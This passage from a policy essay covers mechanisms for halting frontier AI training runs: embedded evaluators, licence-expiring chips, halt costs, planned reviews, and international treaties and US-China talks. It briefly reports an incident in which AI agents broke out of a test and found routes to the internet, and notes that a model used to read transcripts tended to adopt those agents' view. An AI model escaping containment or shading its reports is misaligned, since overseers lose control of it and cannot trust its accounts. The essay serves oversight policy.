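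The investigation of the July incident shows why continuing access matters. The three investigators arrived on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data, so they spent six days there in total. They couldn't query the main research model or search OpenAI's systems directly, so they depended on the records the company gave them.

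Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and could have misled them without their noticing. Their report appeared on 26 August, 38 days after the alert. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

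To order a temporary halt, a supervisor would need to know that agents had broken out of their test and that the company couldn't be sure of containing them, but it wouldn't need a full investigation. An evaluator with employee-like access might have learned both facts from the staff on 27 June, although six people can't read every alert at a company running many thousands of agents. The evaluator could also have agreed with the on-call staff that the test could continue.

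As private organisations, the evaluators have no legal authority to halt a run. They can warn managers and eventually the public, but a published report is a slow way to raise an alarm, particularly if the company can ask for a delay. They also depend on the company's continued goodwill. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

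A law could solve part of this by letting embedded evaluators report urgent dangers to a supervisor immediately and in confidence, even if their contracts forbid it. It could also protect their access after an unwelcome report. The supervisor would still have to decide whether to order a halt, but the report could arrive in minutes instead of three days.

### Chips that stop unless someone renews their licence

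Embedded evaluators and Control Room both assume that the developer will carry out the order. Some researchers want chips that stop even if the developer refuses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*, a June 2025 paper by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, includes this idea, known as offline licensing, in a wider plan for controlling AI hardware.

Each chip would hold a licence for a limited amount of work. To continue past that limit, it would need a new licence signed with a regulator's secret key, and it would check the signature before continuing. The owner could load the licence by hand, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection. To halt a run, the regulator would stop issuing licences for the chips being used. The run would stop when the existing licences ran out, without anyone having to enter the data centre.

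The length of the licence determines how soon the chips stop. If each licence covers a week of continuous use and the decision to halt comes at a random moment, the chips will run for another three and a half days on average. With daily licences the average is 12 hours. Licensing is much slower than Control Room, so it is mainly useful as a backup if a developer ignores an order.

The technology isn't ready. The Pause Button paper is a policy proposal, and nobody has shown that such licensing can control a large cluster whose owner wants to defeat it. In 2024 James Petrie, a researcher on AI hardware, estimated that a software update could bring a basic version within a year to existing chips with certain common security features, which Nvidia's H100 appears to have. Owners would have to install the update, though, and a determined owner with the right equipment could tamper with the chips.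 Petrie's design relies on it being hard to tamper with thousands of them.

Licensing creates new dangers too. Anyone who stole the signing key could keep forbidden runs going. If the licensing office broke down for longer than a licence lasts, every licensed chip would stop, including those that hospitals or banks rely on. Longer licences reduce the risk of such a shutdown but make a halt slower.

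A government could punish a company without issuing an order that a court could review, by delaying the paperwork and letting the company's licences expire. To prevent this, a statute would have to treat an unexplained delay as a halt order, with the same right to challenge it.

### The price of a mistaken halt

At $2.50 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost the $6 million a day mentioned earlier. This is close to the maximum daily cost of idling them, because the owner saves some electricity and may be able to use the chips for other work.

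Delay also reduces sales. The finished model in the earlier example was worth $8 billion. If it earned that evenly over a year before a better model replaced it, each day of delay would cost about $22 million.

| Length of halt | Idle chips | Lost sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $0.25 million | $0.9 million | $1.2 million |
| 1 day | $6 million | $22 million | $28 million |
| 11 days (OpenAI's September pause) | $66 million | $241 million | $307 million |
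| 45 days (limit of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act) | $270 million | $986 million | $1.26 billion |

Lost sales are more than three-quarters of the total, and the estimate may be too low. If a halt lets a competitor release a similar model first, some customers will never come back. But much of what the company loses goes to its competitors, so society loses less than the company does.

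A one-day halt is worth its $28 million cost if it has more than about a 1 in 36,000 chance of preventing a $1 trillion catastrophe. For an incident that would cause $1 billion in damage, the chance has to be more than about 1 in 36. A supervisor could therefore tolerate many false alarms about catastrophes, but far fewer about ordinary hacking. It could order a halt of a few hours on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence before extending it to weeks.

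Monitoring is cheaper than stopping. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation the monitored models use to produce output. If half the chips in the example were producing output, monitoring would cost about $600,000 a day, a tenth of what it costs to leave the whole cluster idle. Good monitoring could pay for itself by preventing a few unnecessary halts.

#### When only one company stops

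A halt that applies to only one developer can help a less careful one. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The following month, Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors, but Siddiqui noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that agreement might be difficult.

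The two-week pause doesn't seem to have set OpenAI back much against its competitors, since the company had launched Astra by 11 September. A halt of several months would set a developer back more. A supervisor could reduce the unfairness to the halted developer by checking whether other developers' runs have the same problem, and halting those that do. But it shouldn't let a dangerous run continue just because a competitor's run is safe.

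### Planned reviews and emergency stops

A planned review is cheaper than an emergency halt because the company knows the date in advance. Suppose a 12-week reinforcement learning run is reviewed every two weeks, and each review takes two days. The five reviews before the run ended would take ten days, which would cost $60 million in chip time if all the chips sat idle. The company could reduce that cost by scheduling repairs or other work for those days. It could also let the run continue while inspectors tested a saved checkpoint, though the model might become more dangerous before the results arrived.

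The burden of proof can also differ. Officials usually need evidence of danger before they can act in an emergency, whereas the law can require the developer to show at a planned review that continuing is safe. OpenAI wants safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning to cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of earlier misbehaviour, but accepts that it will be hard to match the rigour of safety arguments in aviation or nuclear power.

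OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide checks that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by ai-today.org, says the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI hasn't specified the threshold or what a developer must do to pass. Common thresholds would spread the burden of waiting more evenly than a halt for one company.

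Reviews every two weeks wouldn't have caught an attack that developed in 13 hours, so they can't replace emergency stops. But an emergency stop should lead to a review before work restarts. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company tested its new safeguards by having its strongest models attack them. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, which engineers could then address.

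OpenAI could have held such a review after it took Artifactory offline on July 5. The security team repaired the flaws it knew about, and the tests resumed two days later. Some staff had known about the message board since May, but the leaders handling the incident didn't understand its importance. If the tests couldn't have restarted until those leaders explained in writing what the agents had been doing, they would have had a good reason to ask those staff.

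## Could an international body halt a run?

A national supervisor cannot halt training runs in other countries. If the United States halted a dangerous run, a developer in China or the United Arab Emirates could carry on with a similar one. Belfield traces one popular remedy to mid-2023, when academics, companies and the UN Secretary-General called for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites around the world but has no power to stop a reactor, so an AI agency with the same powers could not halt a run.

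### What the nuclear agency can do

The IAEA opened in 1957, and its inspections expanded after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Countries that join the treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and agree to let the agency check. Its inspectors count nuclear material, take samples, attach seals and install cameras.

If a country breaks its agreement, the agency's 35-country board can find it non-compliant by majority vote. The board can demand a correction, suspend technical help and report the country to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either. The country's own government or regulator still decides whether to switch off a reactor.

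North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two more sites, and North Korea refused. The agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council on 1 April, and in May the Council asked the country to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the main reactor from 1994 until the end of 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Five days later the Council imposed broad sanctions, more than 13 years after the board's first report.

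An exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran in August 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council the following February. The first sanctions came in December 2006, but Iran kept enriching uranium anyway. A deal in 2015 limited its programme, but the United States left the deal in 2018. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran non-compliant. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later.

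In both countries, the inspectors knew about the problem long before governments agreed on a response. Similarly, OpenAI's staff saw the warning in June 2026 and didn't act on it. The nuclear agency could tolerate such delays better because a bomb programme takes years, while a training run may finish in three months. The nuclear record does include some successes. Only a handful of countries have nuclear weapons, and inspectors confirmed that North Korea's reactor stayed off for eight years, although a deal between governments had switched it off.

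### The authority that would have owned the plants

The first American plan for controlling nuclear technology went much further. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every potentially dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Countries could do safer work under licence. The authority could have closed a dangerous plant by telling its own staff to do so, without having to order anyone else to stop.

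International ownership would also have made cheating easier to recognise. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, on which the plan was based, questioned whether inspectors could police nationally owned plants, because the same plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, finding one run by anyone else would prove a violation. AI inspectors have the same difficulty telling forbidden training from permitted training.

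Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first. It would not accept most of the powers that would have made the authority effective. On 30 December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

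### A treaty against large training runs

The most detailed AI proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In November 2025 four of its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article. They want to stop progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They would therefore ban most frontier training in advance instead of waiting for a particular run to become dangerous.

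| Training run | Rule | Time on the earlier example's 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to 4 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Approval before the start, then monitoring | 4 minutes to 7 hours |
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned | More than 7 hours |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned | More than 42 minutes |

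The ban's threshold is a tenth of the European Union's and a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's. The ban would cover the distilled model at 5 × 10^24 operations, which none of the American bills would cover. The rule in the last row would end large reinforcement learning runs on today's models, although companies could keep selling the models as they are. The technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

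To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to put its AI chips in declared sites open to inspection. This applies to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The size limit complements the training limits because a cluster just under it, running at full speed, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

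The draft also bans research into better training methods. Without the ban, permitted runs would produce more capable models every year, and inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues call the restriction regrettable but necessary. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations.

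#### Who could stop a run under the draft?

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. A technical body with a director-general would operate under the Council. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could start, the developer's government would have to hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. During the run, the technical body could ask for checkpoints. If these showed worrying abilities or behaviour, the body could order a pause to that run or to a whole class of runs. The government of the country where the chips are would have to make the developer obey, and would also have to halt any run it discovered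 above the limits.

Either country's inspector can prevent a run from starting, but once it has started, either country can veto a pause. If China had an approved run under way and the technical body ordered a pause after an alarming checkpoint, China could apparently veto the order. The draft could avoid this by requiring both inspectors to renew their approval at set points, so that the run would stop if either had doubts.

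The director-general may already have a way around the veto. In an emergency, the director-general can change the compute thresholds at once, and the change lasts 30 days before it needs the Council's approval. Lowering the limit below the size of the run would make it illegal to continue the run for those 30 days. This would be a clumsy way to stop one run, because it would also stop every other run of that size.

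#### If a government refuses

A country that suspected another of cheating could raise the matter with it directly. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then send inspectors, and the accused would have 24 hours to let them in. If the Council found a violation, it could call for sanctions or require the country to give up hardware.

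All this requires consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a Council member under suspicion, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft borrows its inspections, handles this better because such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member council vote to stop it. However, no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

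As a last resort, the draft lets a country act without the Council. If the country has credible evidence that somebody is pursuing superintelligence, it may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging the work through computer networks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. It should normally try sanctions first, and it would have to announce publicly what it was attacking, why, and when it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

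Scher and colleagues justify the threat of force by pointing out that governments already claim a right to defend themselves, as the strikes on Iran showed. They argue that writing the threat down makes it a better deterrent and allows some limits on its use. This is reasonable for a small country with one secret data centre, but much less convincing between nuclear powers, because a promise not to retaliate would mean little after missiles had hit a site near Beijing or in Texas. Inspectors' methods also produce false alarms, which could then start a war.

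Under the draft treaty, a country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and would remain a possible target. These conditions are meant to keep a country from doing what North Korea did when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its reactor. The researchers also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

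#### Is the draft already out of date?

The draft controls training and mostly leaves inference alone. Scher and colleagues say this works only if governments act before anyone has trained a dangerous system, since afterwards they would also have to control how people run it, which is more intrusive. If the hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra already counts as dangerous, the treaty would need a section on controlling its use, which nobody has yet written. The draft would still prevent the next, more capable model, but Astra could keep running in data centres that inspectors had checked only for training.

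### National regulators with an international inspector

Belfield's plan is less drastic and doesn't aim to stop frontier AI. It has four institutions. The first is the national regulator, which approves runs and halts those that break the rules. An International AI Agency would align national rules and check that countries applied them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology by helping poorer countries benefit from it.

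Government institutes in different countries already test frontier models, and their shared methods could become the agency's first standards. Remote checks would follow, then visits to data centres. Belfield expects this to take a long time, noting that the IAEA's standard inspection agreement came 13 years after the IAEA was founded.

A third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would provide the penalty. Its members would not sell large numbers of the newest AI chips to a country unless the agency had found that the country met its standards. Belfield thinks such an embargo would be easier to maintain than one on nuclear equipment. Many stages of AI chip production depend on a single company, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Chips also become outdated quickly, so a country can't stockpile enough for the next decade.

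A chip embargo would take a year or two to hurt a country that refused to halt a run. The chips it already owned would keep working, so the run would finish, and the country's developers would lose out only when they couldn't buy the next generation. That prospect might be enough to make a government adopt proper rules in the first place, but it wouldn't stop the training of a model that was weeks from becoming dangerous.

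The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. Private and national projects could later merge into it. The United States would probably make the main decisions after consulting the others, so it could halt a run much as Baruch's authority could have closed a plant. Belfield ranks this project above private or national ones for safety and legitimacy, but last for feasibility. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, so this one would have no authority over Chinese runs.

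| Arrangement | Who orders the halt? | Who carries it out? | What if a state refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, for a reactor | The country's own regulator or government | The plant's operator | A report to the Security Council, and perhaps sanctions |
| Baruch Plan | The international authority, as owner or manager | Its own staff | Punishment that no country could veto |
| 2025 draft treaty | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it | The government where the chips are | Sanctions, loss of hardware, sabotage or attack |
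| Belfield's agency and chips agreement | The national regulator | The developer | No more advanced chips |
| Belfield's joint project | Probably the US government | The project's staff | Allies could withdraw; rivals would be outside it |

### Can rivals agree to this?

The draft treaty needs the United States and China to give each other a veto over AI. The proposal concedes that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. It argues that leaders would change their minds if they understood that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, which would make cheating pointless. But a government that thinks it could control a superintelligence would not be persuaded, and would have a strong reason to sign the treaty and build one secretly.

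Belfield assumes that the United States and China will remain rivals. The agency would probably consist of the United States and its allies, because China objects to the American chip controls and the allies fear Chinese spies. Excluding China makes an agreement much easier to reach, but the agency couldn't inspect the country most likely to continue a run that the United States had halted. The chips agreement would also put little pressure on China, which already can't buy the best American chips. Belfield points out that it would at least let China get them by accepting inspections.

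Taiwan is another difficulty, since it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. The draft treaty suggests copying an arrangement from nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States.

#### Foreign inspectors in the building

An American company would not want Chinese inspectors reading its training code. The draft treaty allows inspectors only supervised access, requires a log of what they look at and forbids them to take away storage devices or data. Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. The ban on frontier training reduces this risk, although they say little about it. Inspectors would see only smaller runs that used approved methods, so there would be fewer secrets to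 steal than if frontier runs continued.

Belfield's agency has a harder problem because the frontier runs would continue. The proposed answer is to inspect only the largest clusters and to examine randomly chosen chips instead of the developer's work. Earlier treaties suggest this may not satisfy industry. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, and the convention still has no inspectors.

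Because of these limits, an inspector who checks chips for tampering wouldn't learn that a checkpoint can break into a bank's computers. Under Belfield's plan, only the national regulator would know that, and other countries would have to trust it to act.

#### Who would control the technology?

Both plans give a lot of power to very few governments. In the draft treaty, two countries control the budget, the rules and the appointment of the director-general, while other countries may comment. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. Belfield admits that other countries might resent the chips agreement as they have resented the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to the rest. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips, might object most.

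Scher and colleagues answer that having no treaty would be worse. They expect that a company would then build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They also note that governments already run surveillance programmes and restrict nuclear research. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but someone who expects it in 50 years, or never, would be accepting a concentration of power now to prevent one that they think is distant or will never happen. Belfield's plan depends less on whether superintelligence is near because it would let countries that follow the rules continue to train frontier models.

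### Where governments stand

At a UN Security Council session on AI that France convened on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that humanity could lose control of the technology. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. Altman wanted international standards, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). None of these requests would give an international body the power to stop a run. Both men said their companies would slow down if necessary, although both companies had released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace.

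The United States opposed even a modest structure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global institutions. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against exclusive technology blocs and said countries should be free to choose their own AI, which sounds like an objection to an agreement such as Belfield's on chips. Fu also urged countries to promote open-source models, which a halt order could not recall once released.

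Britain was the most ambitious of the large powers. Ed Miliband, its foreign secretary, said that when Britain leads the G20 in 2027 it will seek one set of global standards for safe AI development. Unlike the allied groups, the G20 includes both the United States and China, along with most other large economies. But it works by consensus, has no inspectors and issues declarations that aren't binding, so if Britain succeeded, national supervisors would have to apply the standards.

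#### The talks between Trump and Xi

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have at least begun to talk. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, and *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that it ended without a formal AI agreement.

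The White House calls the talks between the United States and China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the White House's name does not imply that the talks are about superintelligence. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that both sides described the subject as risks and benefits, and that the first meeting was due by November.

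The incident channel could be useful in a case like the July break-in. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick message might persuade Beijing that the attack wasn't an act of war. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

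Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement covers the use of finished systems, not their training.

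BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither government appears to have published such guardrails, so it would be unwise to read much into the phrase. The article also reported that the United States tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting, which suggests that competition still comes first.

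The researchers who drafted the treaty describe stages that could lead up to the full agreement. The second stage includes secure communication between senior officials and advance notice of major training runs. The governments have promised secure communication but not advance notice. Advance notice would be a sensible next request because it reveals no weights or code, and the United States and Russia have long given each other notice of missile launches.

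### A treaty body or coordinated supervisors?

Countries can stop something at the same time without an international authority. In 2019, national regulators made their own decisions to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, and each decision put pressure on the other countries. The UN's aviation agency sets safety standards, but it didn't order the groundings.

AI supervisors could work the same way, with a few rules agreed in advance. A supervisor that halted a run would tell its counterparts within a day and share the test results but not the weights. The others would check their own developers for the same problem. They would also forbid anyone on their territory to continue the halted run from a checkpoint, so that a company couldn't evade the order by moving the files abroad. Each order would rest on national law and go before national courts, and no other country could veto it.

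Supervisors would still need a way to deal with a country that attracted developers by having no rules. Belfield mentions a rival proposal, by Robert Trager and colleagues, for an international organisation that would certify whole countries instead of inspecting data centres. It is modelled partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fall short. The list has no legal force, but it makes foreign banks warier of the countries on it. This pressure worked on Pakistan, which passed a series of laws to get off the list, but it took four years, from 2018 to 2022.

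Neither arrangement would halt a run faster than a national order. A government that used the draft treaty's complaint procedure before asking for an inspection could wait six days for inspectors to arrive, plus however long the Council took to agree. Developers and national supervisors would still handle emergency stops.

The international body becomes more useful when a halt has to last. Suppose the United States stops a run because a checkpoint can break into well-defended networks, and the closest Chinese developer is about six months behind, the gap Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025. A 45-day halt, the longest the FRONTIER Act allows for a provisional order, would use up a quarter of that lead. The government might accept this without asking China for anything. A year-long halt would let the Chinese developer overtake, so the United States would want China to stop too, with proof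 that it had.

The United States and China can't inspect each other's data centres, and neither would trust the other's assurance that a run had stopped. An inspectorate that both countries accepted could visit the sites and confirm that the chips had stopped, as the IAEA confirmed from 1994 that North Korea's reactor was shut down. The inspectorate wouldn't need the power to order a halt, because each government would already have ordered one in its own country.

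The American and Chinese governments would both need a domestic law that let them order a halt. The United States still lacks one, while China's government has many informal ways to make a company obey. Until Congress passes one, an American president who promised China a halt might have to rely on the companies to agree.
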